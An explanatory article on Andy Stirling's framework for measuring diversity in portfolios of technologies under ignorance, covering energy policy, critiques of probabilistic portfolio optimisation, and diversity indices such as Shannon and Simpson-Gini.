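# Stirling's variety, balance and disparity framework for diversity under ignorance

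## What problem was the framework meant to solve?

Stirling's diversity framework is a method for judging how diverse a set of technologies, investments or policies is, and for deciding how much performance to give up to make it more diverse. Andy Stirling, a professor at the Science Policy Research Unit of the University of Sussex, first built it for electricity supply and later extended it to fields such as research funding and conservation. He intended it for decisions in which nobody has grounds for assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes, or even for listing them all. A portfolio is any total that someone divides among several options, such as a country's electricity output or a research budget, and an option's share is the fraction it receives. Stirling considers a portfolio more diverse when it contains more kinds of option (variety), when the shares are more even across them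 (balance) and when the kinds differ more from one another (disparity).

Stirling set out the framework in four main works: *Diversity and ignorance in electricity supply investment* (1994), *On the Economics and Analysis of Diversity* (1998), *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (2007) and *Multicriteria diversity analysis* (2010).

### "Diversity" in British electricity policy

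In the late 1980s and early 1990s, as the British government was privatising the national electricity industry, diversity became prominent in the debate over what the state should keep supporting. According to Stirling's 1994 article, the need for diversity had been used to justify important investment decisions and was now the main argument for continued large-scale government intervention. Yet the concept had no formal basis. Stirling asked why diversity was good, what counted as diversifying, which things should be diversified, and how much performance in other respects was worth giving up for it.

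How diverse an electricity system appears depends on what is counted. A country might burn only gas but buy it from ten suppliers, or burn five fuels in power stations that all belong to one company. Yoshizawa, Stirling and Suzuki (2009), in *Electricity System Diversity in the UK and Japan*, list many respects in which a system can be more or less diverse, including fuels, supply routes, trading companies, equipment makers and labour unions. An advocate can therefore present the gas-burning country as diverse or concentrated by choosing which of these to count.

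Stirling uses the term "special pleading" for appeals to diversity made on behalf of a favoured option. His example, in the 1998 paper, is policy on the British nuclear industry during privatisation. He writes that appeals to diversity are an attractive strategy for anyone defending a technology that is in decline, possibly for good reasons, because hardly anyone is against diversity. In the 2007 paper, he explains that the logical fault is to treat diversity as a quality of the favoured option when it is a property of the whole system. Nuclear power would make a system that runs on coal and gas more diverse, but so would wind or tidal power, so saying only that nuclear power would add diversity gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

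In 1994 the government was about to hold a Nuclear Review, and Stirling presented his results as relevant to how much support nuclear power should receive relative to renewable energy. He borrowed an index of diversity from information theory and used it to estimate how much the government was implicitly willing to pay for diversity in the electricity mix. A government that backs a more expensive mix for the sake of diversity is in effect paying extra for that diversity, and without some way to measure diversity, nobody can judge whether the price is high or low.

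Grubb, Butler and Sinden write in *Diversity and Security in UK Electricity Generation* that Stirling gave the first quantified treatment of diversity in energy systems analysis. They also quote the Department of Trade and Industry's 1998 definition of diversity as "avoiding excessive reliance on any single technology, fuel or other factor". That definition rules out depending entirely on one technology or fuel, but it does not specify how much reliance is excessive or provide a way to rank two mixed systems.

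Grubb and colleagues note that much of the British debate concerned dependence on imported fuel, although the major interruptions of the previous three decades had come from miners' strikes, domestic blockades of fuel depots and occasional power cuts. This history shows that a policy aimed at the most discussed threat can miss the ones that occur. It does not by itself show that planners face surprises they could never have listed, because they could have imagined a miners' strike.

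Quantifying diversity did not end misuse of the term. Sixteen years after the first article, Stirling still described policy analysis of energy diversity as open to special pleading.

### Why want diversity, and what does it cost?

The 1998 paper gives four reasons for wanting diversity. The one closest to the electricity debate is protection against ignorance, meaning not knowing what could happen. If an option fails for a reason nobody foresaw, a system with other, different options can shift to them. Diversity also lets a decision maker take advantage of good surprises.

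Diversity may also foster innovation, because new ideas often come from contact between unlike disciplines or firms. Stirling cites studies in which the growth of cities correlates with the diversity of their industries, though this correlation is suggestive at most, since a growing city also attracts new industries. He also cites Grabher and Stark, who studied regional economies in northern Italy and eastern Europe. They found that diversity can become so "noisy" that it hampers the selection of what works, and that loose links between firms best support adaptation. For innovation, then, the amount of contact between options matters, as well as how many there are and how much they differ.

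Another reason for diversity is to avoid lock-in, in which a market settles on one technology and cannot easily leave it. The economist Brian Arthur showed that increasing returns can cause this. As more people adopt a technology, it becomes cheaper and more familiar, which attracts more adopters. A design that leads early can win even if a slower rival would have been better in the long run. Stirling's examples include the QWERTY keyboard and the light-water nuclear reactor. He concedes that these cases are contested, and that they are hard to prove because they depend on how good an alternative that nobody chose would have been. Deliberately supporting several technologies keeps some of those alternatives available.

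The remaining reason concerns conflicting values. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of options into one social ranking can satisfy a short list of apparently mild conditions, such as the absence of a dictator. Stirling infers that there is in general no single best technology for society as a whole, and suggests that a mixed portfolio may accommodate people who could never agree on one option. This is politically plausible, but Arrow's theorem does not establish it. People can also disagree about how much of each option the portfolio should contain, and if their rankings of whole portfolios may take any form, the theorem applies to those rankings too.

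Stirling concedes at some length that diversity has drawbacks. Spreading production over many technologies sacrifices economies of scale. It raises transaction costs, because buyers, operators and regulators need to know about more technologies. It also forgoes the benefits of standardisation. Stirling cites American nuclear power as a case of misplaced diversity, because the United States built reactors to many designs and did worse than France, which standardised. The 2007 paper adds that diversity may reduce accountability, and it identifies a drawback that good management cannot remove. If the options already in a portfolio are those that perform best, diversifying means moving resources to options that people expect to perform worse.

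Diversity can partly offset some of these costs. Running several technologies can bring economies of scope, and diversity helps some kinds of learning, though standardisation helps others. Stirling reasons that diversity is worth less to decision makers the more confident they are in their appraisal of each individual option.

### The tool that already existed

Finance had a formal theory of diversification long before this debate. In mean-variance analysis, an investor decides what share of a portfolio to put into each option by weighing the portfolio's expected return against the variance of that return. The expected return is the average of the possible returns, each weighted by its probability, and the variance is the average squared distance from the expected return, weighted in the same way. The covariance of two options measures how far their returns move together. Dividing it by the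 product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. For shares p₁ and p₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the variance of a two-option portfolio is p₁²σ₁² + p₂²σ₂² + 2p₁p₂ρσ₁σ₂. Suppose both options have an expected return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and an investor puts half the money into each. The expected return stays at 8 per cent whatever the correlation. The standard deviation stays at 20 points if the two returns always move in step (ρ = 1), but falls to about 17.3 points with a correlation of 0.5 and to about 14.1 with no correlation. Any correlation below 1 makes this portfolio less risky than either option alone.

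The same arithmetic works for physical systems. Grubb and colleagues compared wind speeds at 1,770 pairs of British recording sites, using records that covered 15 to 20 years, and found that the correlation falls with distance and is very low for sites far apart. Wind farms in different regions therefore produce a steadier total than the same number of turbines in one place. The method can be used here because people have measured wind speeds repeatedly for years and the weather is likely to go on behaving in much the same way. Stirling notes that in finance the covariances come from past movements in stock prices, but he denies that anyone has comparable figures for the largest and most novel choices of technology.

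### Four states of knowledge

Stirling sorts decisions by two kinds of knowledge to show where such figures exist. The first is knowledge about likelihoods, which may have a firm basis (such as long records of similar events), a shaky one (such as experts' best judgement) or none. The second is whether people can define the set of possible outcomes. Combining the two gives the grid below. Its labels come from the 1998 paper and a later version in *Towards innovation democracy?* (2014), which Stirling wrote for the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser.

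| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes poorly defined or in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Some basis for probabilities | Risk: familiar safety hazards in urban transport | Fuzziness (1998) or ambiguity (later): rival strategies for farming |
| No basis for probabilities | Strict uncertainty: the regulation of nanotechnologies | Ignorance: CFCs before the discovery that they damage the ozone layer |

Mean-variance analysis is suited to risk, where the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities can be estimated. A city's transport authority knows what kinds of accident occur and has counted them for years, so it can reasonably use past frequencies as a guide to next year's. Under strict uncertainty, a notion Stirling takes from the economist Frank Knight, the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. Regulators may be able to name the harms a new nanomaterial could do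 while equally reasonable experts disagree about how likely each one is. In the 1998 grid, Stirling recommends scenario analysis for this condition, working through the consequences of each possible outcome without ranking the outcomes by probability.

The upper right-hand cell of the grid was labelled "fuzziness" in 1998 and "ambiguity" in 2014. Fuzziness meant that categories were blurred. Wind turbines, for instance, can spoil a valley to a greater or lesser degree, which fuzzy logic expresses as a number between 0 and 1. Ambiguity arises when people disagree. Two parties to a dispute over farming may accept the same forecasts of yields and pesticide use but still differ over which is the benefit, which is the harm, and which alternatives to compare. The change brought conflicts of value into the grid. In 1998 Stirling had used Arrow's theorem to treat these conflicts separately, as a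 reason for wanting diversity. In 2014 he cited Arrow to explain why risk assessment cannot settle a case of ambiguity.

Ignorance is the condition for which Stirling prescribes diversity. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as aerosol propellants, and these chemicals damaged the ozone layer. In Stirling's account of the early history of the case, nobody had considered this outcome, even as an unlikely one, because the mechanism was unknown. He says the same of BSE, the cattle disease. Ignorance can also hide benefits. Bell Labs was at first reluctant to patent the laser because it saw no use for it, an episode that Stirling takes from the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg.

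The four conditions are aspects of a state of knowledge, and one technology can show several of them at once. The 2014 paper, for example, treats nanotechnology as a case of strict uncertainty and returns to it when discussing ignorance. No one can say what is missing from the list of possible outcomes in a present case of ignorance, so the clearest examples all come from hindsight. Stirling describes where to suspect ignorance instead of offering a test for it. He points to actions that are large in scale, long-lived, slow to develop or politically sensitive. A nuclear power station has all of these features.

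## Why does Stirling reject probabilistic portfolio optimisation under ignorance?

A planner who suspects ignorance could still run a mean-variance calculation, using experts' estimates wherever records are missing. In the 1998 paper, Stirling asks what a separate strategy of diversification could add to portfolio theory and to expected utility maximisation, which means choosing the action whose outcomes have the highest average value when weighted by their probabilities. He answers that these methods need information that nobody has in the cases where diversity matters most. His argument runs as follows:

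1. Probabilities based on frequencies need a series of comparable trials. Large, unique or irreversible decisions have no such series.
2. Probabilities based on judgement need no trials, but they make the result depend on how analysts frame the problem. Slightly different and equally reasonable inputs can give very different answers.
3. Under ignorance, the list of possible outcomes is itself incomplete. This defeats probabilistic methods, and also methods that use no probabilities but still need the list, such as scenario analysis.
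4. Covariances come from past data or from scenarios that an analyst has chosen. Both are least reliable when surprise matters most.
5. Probabilistic optimisation therefore does not apply under ignorance.
6. People can describe the options they have more easily than they can describe every possible future and its likelihood.
7. Under ignorance, decision makers should therefore attend to the options, and deliberately spread resources over different ones.

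Rejecting optimisation does not by itself justify diversification, because there are other ways to respond to ignorance. Stirling lists several, including flexibility, modularity, redundancy and option contracts, which give the holder the right but not the obligation to buy later. He ranks diversification "arguably foremost" among them.

### Frequencies and expert judgement

A country decides whether to build a fleet of reactors once, under one set of regulators, fuel prices and political conditions, with no record of a hundred similar countries making the same choice. Stirling concludes that frequency-based methods do not apply to many of the most important decisions in an economy. He acknowledges that people often regard finance as an exception, because investors have short time horizons and care mainly about money.

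A unique decision can still have parts that recur. Fuel prices, construction delays and unplanned shutdowns all have records, and an analyst can use the cost overruns of past reactors to estimate the overrun on the next one. These frequencies remain usable even though the decision as a whole has no comparable trials. The lack of such trials matters most for the parts without precedent, such as how voters would react to a new kind of accident, and for judging whether past reactors are similar enough to the next one.

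Bayesians don't need trials because they treat a probability as a degree of belief. To support his case against frequencies, Stirling quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti's remark that "probability does not exist". De Finetti, a founder of the subjective approach, meant that probability does not exist outside people's minds, and he thought people could properly assign probabilities to unique events. His remark therefore supports the case against frequencies but is not an argument against Bayesians.

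Stirling objects that Bayesians need "heroic aspirations to complete information" about options, outcomes and prior circumstances. He adds that even the ranking of two options can be indeterminate when their probability distributions overlap and have irregular shapes. For example, one technology might be cheaper on average but carry a small chance of ruinous cost. A Bayesian can reply that the ranking becomes determinate once the decision maker states how much she dislikes large losses.

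The objection that probabilistic optimisation is sensitive to its inputs is harder to dismiss, but a Bayesian can respond by reporting how the answer changes as the inputs change. Stirling's method needs the same treatment, since its results also depend on judgements about performance and difference. Stirling accepts this, and wrote more generally in 2014 that no single definitive calculation gives the most rational balance of resources between paths of innovation. Sensitivity to judgement is therefore a reason not to present one optimised portfolio as the answer, whichever method produced it.

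### Optimisation with plentiful data

Stock market data can show how much small errors in the inputs can matter. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 methods of choosing a portfolio with the 1/N rule, which gives every asset an equal share. The methods included standard mean-variance analysis and extensions that other researchers had designed to reduce the effect of estimation errors. In this out-of-sample comparison, each method used only past returns to choose its shares, and DeMiguel and colleagues then measured performance on later returns.

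In tests on seven datasets, none of the 14 methods was consistently better than equal shares on any of three measures: the Sharpe ratio, the certainty-equivalent return and turnover. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. The certainty-equivalent return is the riskless return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio. Turnover is the amount of trading a method requires.

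*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), an earlier draft of the study, gives an example of how this happens. Two assets each have a true expected return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If an investor wrongly estimates the first asset's expected return at 9 per cent, mean-variance analysis puts 635 per cent of the investor's money into the first asset and minus 535 per cent into the second. The negative share means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. The portfolio's true expected return is still 8 per cent, but its standard deviation rises from about 20 points to about 26.

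This example is extreme because the correlation is nearly perfect. With a correlation of 0.5, the same one-point mistake would give shares of about 59 and 41 per cent. An electricity planner also could not reach the portfolio in the example, because a country cannot hold a negative share of coal power. Without negative shares, the mistake would lead the planner to put everything into the first asset. That would remove all diversification, but it does little harm when the two assets are almost identical.

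DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how many months of past returns standard mean-variance analysis would need before it could be expected to beat equal shares. Using figures that matched the American stock market, they estimated about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and about 6,000 months for 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. In the draft, the researchers add that optimisation does better with few assets, because there is less to estimate. An electricity planner has only a handful of technologies to consider, but also has much less relevant data than an investor in shares.

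Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Again no method beat equal shares on every dataset and measure, but more methods won on particular datasets than in the original. Results for standard mean-variance analysis varied widely. On American industry portfolios, its monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.06, against 0.22 for equal shares, although an investor who had known the returns in advance could have reached 0.55. On a dataset of 24 portfolios, which included groups of stocks sorted by company size and book value, its Sharpe ratio was 0.42, against 0.19 for equal shares, but its certainty-equivalent return was lower.

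The method that most often beat equal shares on the Sharpe ratio chooses shares so that each asset contributes equally to the portfolio's risk, which requires no estimates of expected returns. This fits the 2006 draft, where DeMiguel and colleagues attribute much more of the poor performance of standard mean-variance analysis to errors in expected returns than to errors in covariances. Another way to reduce the number of estimates is to use each asset's variance and ignore the covariances, which *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) presents as a good compromise.

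Whether optimisation beats equal shares also depends on the data. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li tested 13 mean-variance rules that other researchers had claimed could beat equal shares. The rules did so on one widely used dataset, but the result reversed when Li examined many datasets together. In Haley's (2025) baseline test, an optimised portfolio did significantly better than equal shares on shortfall, a measure of losses, in all eleven stock-market sectors, but its success varied with the sector and with how erratic the test data were.

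These studies concern estimation error. The investors had long records of monthly returns, and every possible outcome was a number on a known scale. The 3,000-month figure comes from a calculation that assumes the probability distribution of returns never changes, so nothing unforeseen can happen in it. The results cannot show what happens under ignorance, but they suggest that if optimisers perform poorly even with decades of stock prices, a planner with a few rough estimates for new technologies should not trust an exact optimum.

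The stock-market results are also weak evidence for Stirling's alternative. DeMiguel and colleagues used equal shares as a benchmark and expressly declined to recommend them as a strategy. The equal-shares rule takes no account of disparity, so a planner who divided gas power into four types and counted wind as one would give gas 80 per cent of the portfolio. Stirling's method also still uses estimates of how well each option will perform. Estimates of expected returns did the most damage in the stock-market study, so replacing covariances with disparities would not solve that problem.

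### An incomplete list of outcomes

Some decision rules need no probabilities. Under maximin, a decision maker picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, and under minimax regret, the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best alternative is smallest. Stirling points out that these rules still require a complete list of outcomes. A manufacturer applying maximin to aerosol propellants before anyone suspected damage to the ozone layer might have chosen CFCs, because the worst outcomes on the list were fires and poisonings, and CFCs had low flammability and toxicity.

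Bayesians can reply that the list of possible outcomes is easy to complete. They add "something not on this list" and give it a probability, perhaps based on how often similar technologies have surprised people before. A person can reasonably believe that an unlisted problem is more likely with a new chemical than with an old one, so Stirling goes too far in treating it as beyond question that probability doesn't apply under ignorance.

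A probability for the extra entry for unlisted causes is still not enough to choose a portfolio. Suppose a planner divides resources equally between two technologies and gives each a 10 per cent chance of ruin from an unlisted cause. The expected loss is 10 per cent of the portfolio whether or not the failures are connected. But the chance of losing everything is 1 per cent if the failures are independent and 10 per cent if every surprise that ruins one technology also ruins the other, in which case the split gives no protection. The planner therefore has to judge, without knowing what the cause would be, how likely the technologies are to fail together.

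One sensible basis for that judgement is how similar the technologies are. Two reactors of the same design probably share more hidden faults than a reactor and a wind farm. A Bayesian could turn this into a joint probability of failure, while Stirling would record it as disparity, so they disagree less than his argument suggests. The Bayesian can then calculate how much a given split between technologies is worth, whereas Stirling has to ask the decision maker for that value separately. The drawback is that the Bayesian's probability looks precise but rests on little more than a judgement of similarity.

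Coherence arguments pose another challenge to Stirling. De Finetti showed that a person whose betting odds break the rules of probability can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. On this view, a planner who chooses consistently but refuses to state probabilities still has them and has only avoided examining them.

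Savage's proof requires a complete list of possible states of the world and the outcome of each action in each state. Under ignorance the planner has neither. Adding "something else" to the list makes it formally complete, but the planner still cannot say what a reactor or a wind farm would yield in that state. Savage also assumed that a person can rank every pair of actions, but a planner who cannot yet rank two portfolios is undecided, not inconsistent. Even where the proof applies, it shows that a consistent person has some probabilities, but not which ones are reasonable.

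The coherence arguments are still useful as a check. A planner who chooses a portfolio for its diversity can work out what beliefs about options failing together would make that portfolio the best choice, and reconsider if those beliefs look absurd.

### Optimising without a single distribution

Other methods are designed for cases where nobody can settle on one probability distribution. In the model that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, an ambiguity-averse decision maker considers a set of plausible distributions and judges each action by its lowest expected utility across that set. Robust optimisation similarly uses ranges of inputs and selects the portfolio that does best in the worst case within those ranges. These methods answer much of the complaint about sensitivity because they include disagreement over the inputs in the calculation.

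They can also justify diversification, depending on what the planner assumes about errors. Suppose two technologies have estimated returns of 8 and 7 per cent, and each estimate could independently be wrong by up to 5 percentage points. The worst cases are 3 and 2 per cent, so a planner who maximises the worst-case return invests everything in the first technology.

Suppose the planner thinks that both estimates are unlikely to be badly wrong at once, and therefore assumes that the squares of the two errors add up to at most 5². For shares p₁ and p₂, the worst-case return is 8p₁ + 7p₂ − 5√(p₁² + p₂²). It reaches its maximum of 4 per cent when the first technology has about 57 per cent of the portfolio and the second about 43 per cent. If the planner raises the limit on the errors from 5 to 10 points, the best shares move to about 54 and 46 per cent, and they approach equality as the limit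 grows.

The two cases use the same estimates and differ in what the planner assumes about errors occurring together. Robust optimisation therefore still requires a judgement about joint failure, even though it does not require a single distribution. The symmetrical assumption in the example also treats the two technologies as equally different from everything else, so with three technologies, two of them nearly identical, it would still push the shares towards a third each.

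Stirling's objection to maximin also suggests an objection to robust optimisation: the planner can only protect against distributions over outcomes that are already on the list. But a robust optimiser can list consequences without listing their causes. A range of returns from total loss to a large profit covers a failed reactor whether the failure comes from corrosion, a strike or something nobody has imagined. This reply is strong if one scale captures everything that matters. The 1998 paper partly answers it, because Stirling argues there that many decisions involve several kinds of performance that people cannot reduce to one measure. For example, a wide range of financial returns from CFCs would not have included damage to the ozone layer.

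In the 2006 draft, DeMiguel and colleagues also report that a "robust" portfolio rule did not outperform equal shares on their stock-market data, though that result, like the others, concerns estimation error.

### Covariance as a measure of difference

When Stirling wrote the 1998 paper, consultants had already applied portfolio theory to diversity in electricity and forestry. They treated two options as different to the extent that their returns or costs did not move together. Stirling objects that this presents ignorance as if it were risk. Calculating a covariance requires assuming either that the past is a good guide or that a chosen set of scenarios is adequate. He calls the ambition to define "all relevant scenarios" self-defeating when the purpose of diversity is to protect against surprise.

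The correlation between two energy options can depend heavily on the scenarios an analyst chooses and the probabilities assigned to them, even when the power stations themselves are unchanged. For example, an analyst might consider two equally likely futures for the cost of electricity from coal and gas. In one, coal power becomes £10 per megawatt-hour more expensive and gas power £10 cheaper, and in the other the reverse happens. The correlation between the two cost changes is −1, and an equal mix of coal and gas removes the risk entirely. A colleague then adds a third future in which a carbon tax raises both costs by £30. If all three futures are equally likely, the correlation rises to 0.5 and an equal mix no longer removes the risk. If the tax has only a 10 per cent chance and the other two futures share the rest equally, the correlation is about −0.05.

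Stirling adds that such exercises usually cover quantities with good records, such as cost, and leave out important factors that are hard to measure. They also often need assumptions about the shape of the probability distributions. These are objections to using covariance as a general measure of difference, though they are weaker in cases like the British wind speeds that Grubb and colleagues compared.

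Stirling notes that diversity can discourage hostile acts as well as limit the damage they do, because an attack on one supplier or fuel achieves less when there are others. The chance of an embargo or a strike therefore depends partly on the portfolio. Standard mean-variance analysis treats these probabilities as fixed before anyone chooses the portfolio shares, so an analyst would have to model the other side's response separately.

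Covariance nevertheless has an advantage over a general measure of difference, because it concerns whether several options do badly at the same time, which diversification is supposed to prevent. A coal station and a wind farm differ in almost every technical respect, but one fault can cut off both if they depend on the same transmission line. An analyst could ask experts to estimate such common exposure directly instead of deriving it from past data. The resulting correlation would resemble a disparity score, and the two play similar parts in the mathematics of portfolio choice.

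### From describing futures to describing options

Nobody can list everything that might happen to an electricity system over forty years, but engineers know what fuel each power station uses, who builds it, how large it is and how long it takes to construct. Stirling bases the positive part of the argument on these features, which he considers more tractable than the nature and likelihood of all possible future states of the world. A planner can spread resources over stations that differ in such features without knowing which event will make those differences useful.

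Stirling draws support from Nathan Rosenberg, who argued that governments should normally avoid championing a single technology, such as nuclear power, or a narrow research programme, such as the American War on Cancer. Rosenberg preferred a deliberately diversified portfolio that would reveal a range of alternatives if priorities changed or a major line of research unexpectedly failed. He was giving an expert opinion on policy, not testing whether diversified programmes do better, but his work shows that the recommendation did not originate with energy planners defending a favourite fuel.

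CFCs show both the value and the limits of describing options rather than possible futures. Before anyone knew about the threat to the ozone layer, chemists knew that CFCs contained chlorine and that hydrocarbon propellants such as butane did not. A manufacturer that had spread its production over chemically different propellants would have had an alternative when the damage came to light, even though nobody had compared propellants by chlorine content with the ozone layer in mind. But the threat to ozone was also a fact about CFCs that people had failed to discover. A full description of an option would include its unknown effects, so ignorance about the future is partly ignorance about the options.

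The most serious objection to the positive step is that choosing which differences to count already assumes something about what could go wrong. A planner who classifies power stations by fuel will see coal, gas and nuclear as three different options. If all three take their cooling water from the same river, a drought could force them to cut output together. A planner who has not thought of drought will probably leave the source of cooling water out of the attributes. The choice of attributes would then depend on a list of threats, which the method was meant to avoid.

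Even analysts who include every attribute have to decide that some differences matter more than others. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every possible property counts equally, including arbitrary combinations of properties, every pair of distinct things shares the same number of properties. A coal station would then be as similar to a wind farm as to another coal station.

Stirling concedes that disparity is "ultimately in the eye of the beholder", but he argues that any appraisal of options requires similar choices, since an analyst comparing technologies has to select criteria such as cost and pollution and decide how much weight to give each. He therefore argues that measuring diversity adds no new conceptual difficulty to appraisal.

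That answer is only partly convincing. Criteria such as cost and pollution express what people care about, which an analyst can learn by asking them. But the attributes that will protect a system against an unforeseen event depend on the event, so an analyst cannot identify them by asking people what they value. Both choices are subjective, and the choice of attributes can also be wrong in a way nobody can detect beforehand.

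Stirling recommends moving back and forth between the assumptions and the results to see which conclusions hold when the attributes or their weights change. He also describes a precaution from his earlier work on electricity, in which the analyst chooses a classification that understates the differences among the options the analysis might otherwise favour. If renewable energy still adds to diversity under a classification unfavourable to it, that conclusion does not depend on a convenient choice of categories. Neither practice can reveal an attribute that nobody has considered, though both make it harder to hide a questionable choice.

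Even if diversity cannot offer complete protection, a defender of the framework can also argue that options that differ in many broad respects, such as fuel, location, scale and supplier, may be less likely to share an unknown weakness than options that differ in only one. This argument assumes that broad differences are related to how options fail, but it does not require anyone to predict the next failure. Researchers could test it using attributes that planners recorded before past surprises, by checking whether the options that looked most different were less likely to fail together.

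## What are variety, balance and disparity, and how does the formula combine them?

A planner who wants to spread resources over different options needs a way to compare the diversity of portfolios. For the 1998 paper, Stirling surveyed how ecologists, palaeontologists, archaeologists, economists and others use the word "diversity". He found that in almost every field it concerns how a quantity is divided among categories, such as animals among species, sales among brands or electricity among types of power station. He drew variety, balance and disparity from this survey, and in the 2007 paper he pairs each with a question.

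Variety is the number of types, so a country that generates electricity from coal, gas and wind has a variety of three. Balance is how evenly the total is divided among the types, and it is greatest when their shares are equal. Disparity is how different the types are from each other. It has a separate value, written d, for each pair, which here means coal and gas, coal and wind, and gas and wind. A convenient scale for d runs from 0, for two types that the analyst regards as identical, to 1, for two that differ as much as any in the comparison.

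Most fields concentrate on one or two of these properties, often because of the evidence they have. Palaeontologists can rarely tell how many individuals of an extinct species were alive at once, so they study disparity, or how different the species were. Ecologists can count individuals and usually take the division into species as given, so they study variety and balance. Economists writing about technology tend to study only variety, by counting firms, products or techniques.

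Stirling also considered whether diversity has further properties. Other researchers had proposed the total size of the system, the structure of food webs, and how uniform the members of a category are. He treats size and food webs as separate subjects of study, and uniformity as an aspect of disparity. In 2007 he still saw no obvious candidate for a fourth property. He based this conclusion on a survey of how people use the word "diversity", so other properties could reasonably apply in a field that uses the word differently.

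### Why one property is not enough

Stirling thinks a place with fifteen species of insects, reptiles and mammals is plainly more diverse than one with twenty kinds of beetle, even though it has less variety. He takes this example from the ecologist Robert May and makes the same point about electricity. He judges an equal mix of coal, nuclear power and renewable energy to be more diverse than an equal mix of lignite, brown coal, oil and gas, even though it has three categories rather than four. "Lignite" and "brown coal" are usually two names for the same fuel, so the variety of the fossil mix depends partly on how the fuels are named, which makes his example stronger than he says.

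A measure that uses only variety and balance ignores how different the options are from one another. In the 1998 paper, Stirling compares two systems with shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The first uses deep-mined hard coal, open-cast hard coal and brown coal, and the second uses deep-mined hard coal, nuclear power and wind. The measure would give both systems the same score because their variety and balance are the same. Balance alone is even less informative, since a system with two equal options is as evenly balanced as one with ten equal options.

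Disparity alone is also inadequate. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a measure of biological diversity that depends only on how different the species are. Stirling objects that it would give the same score whether a rare species had a healthy breeding population or a single surviving animal. In a market with four technologies, such a measure would not change if one grew from a quarter of sales to 99 per cent, as long as the other three survived.

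The properties also depend on one another. An analyst must decide which differences make two things separate types before she can count the types in a portfolio. "Renewable energy" is one category if she cares mainly about carbon emissions, but wind, solar, hydro, tidal, biomass and landfill gas are six if she cares about equipment and weather. Even an analyst who only counts fuels has therefore made a judgement about disparity, perhaps without writing it down.

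### Two indices of variety and balance

Ecologists had long combined variety and balance into a single number. The best-known formula is the Shannon index, which comes from information theory, where Claude Shannon used it to measure uncertainty about a message. Stirling had used it in his 1994 study of electricity. The index, −Σ p ln p, is the sum of each share multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. It is zero when one option has the whole portfolio and reaches ln n when n options have equal shares.

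The Simpson-Gini index is 1 − Σ p², where p is each option's share of the portfolio. It equals the probability that two units picked at random from the portfolio belong to different options. If a country gets half its electricity from coal and half from gas, two randomly chosen units come from different fuels half the time, so the index is 0.5. Corrado Gini published the measure in 1912, and Edward Simpson brought the sum of squares into ecology in 1949. The index differs from the Gini coefficient of income inequality. American competition authorities measure market concentration with the sum of squared market shares, which they call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

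Any sensible index will rate one portfolio as more diverse than another if it has both more options and more equal shares. When one portfolio has more options and the other is better balanced, the ranking can depend on the index. Suppose one portfolio has five options with shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has three options with equal shares. The Shannon index is higher for the portfolio with five options (1.23 versus 1.10), but the Simpson-Gini index is higher for the one with three (0.67 versus 0.60).

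The indices disagree because squaring a small share makes it very small. The four minor options together make up 40 per cent of the first system but contribute only 0.04 to the sum of squares, while the dominant option contributes 0.36. The ecologist Mark Hill showed in 1973 that both indices belong to one family, with the formula (Σ pᵃ)^(1/(1−a)). A higher value of a reduces the influence of small options. The result is an "effective number" of options, which is the number of equally sized options that would give the same score.

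| Value of a | What the formula gives | Shares of 0.6 and four of 0.1 | Three equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of options | 5 | 3 |
| Approaching 1 | Exponential of the Shannon index | 3.41 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 divided by the sum of squared shares | 2.5 | 3 |
| Approaching infinity | 1 divided by the largest share | 1.67 | 3 |

The two systems swap rank when a passes about 1.35. The mathematics doesn't determine which side of that point is correct, so the choice depends on what the diversity is for. A technology with a 10 per cent share keeps engineers, suppliers and regulators familiar with it and might expand quickly if the dominant one failed. That is a reason to give small options weight. A planner who is more worried about losing most of the supply overnight should pay more attention to the 60 per cent share.

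Stirling concludes that even popular, apparently neutral indices contain a hidden weighting of variety against balance. He says this weighting is affected by both the exponent in the Simpson index and the base of the logarithm in the Shannon index. He is right about the exponent, but changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every Shannon score by the same constant, so it cannot affect which of two portfolios scores higher.

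A more serious weakness for policy is that neither index uses information about disparity. If we relabel half of the coal in the half-coal, half-gas system as a new type, perhaps because it comes from another mine, the shares become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The Shannon index rises from 0.69 to 1.04 and the Simpson-Gini index from 0.5 to 0.625, although every power station burns the same fuel as before.

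### Ten requirements

In 2007 Stirling listed ten features that a general measure of diversity should have. The table groups them by purpose and gives his number for each in brackets.

| Purpose | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Setting the zero point | The measure is zero if there is only one option (1) or if all the options are effectively identical (5). |
| Responding correctly to each property | With equal shares and equal disparities, it rises with the number of options (2). For a given variety and disparity, it rises with balance and is highest at equal shares (3). For a given variety and balance, it rises with the total disparity (4). |
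| Coping with disputed categories | It can accommodate any view about which differences matter (6). For any one such view, it does not depend on how someone partitions the system into categories (7). |
| Being usable in decisions | It is no more complicated than necessary (8). It makes the weights on variety, balance and disparity explicit (9). Analysts can combine it with other concerns about the system or its options (10). |

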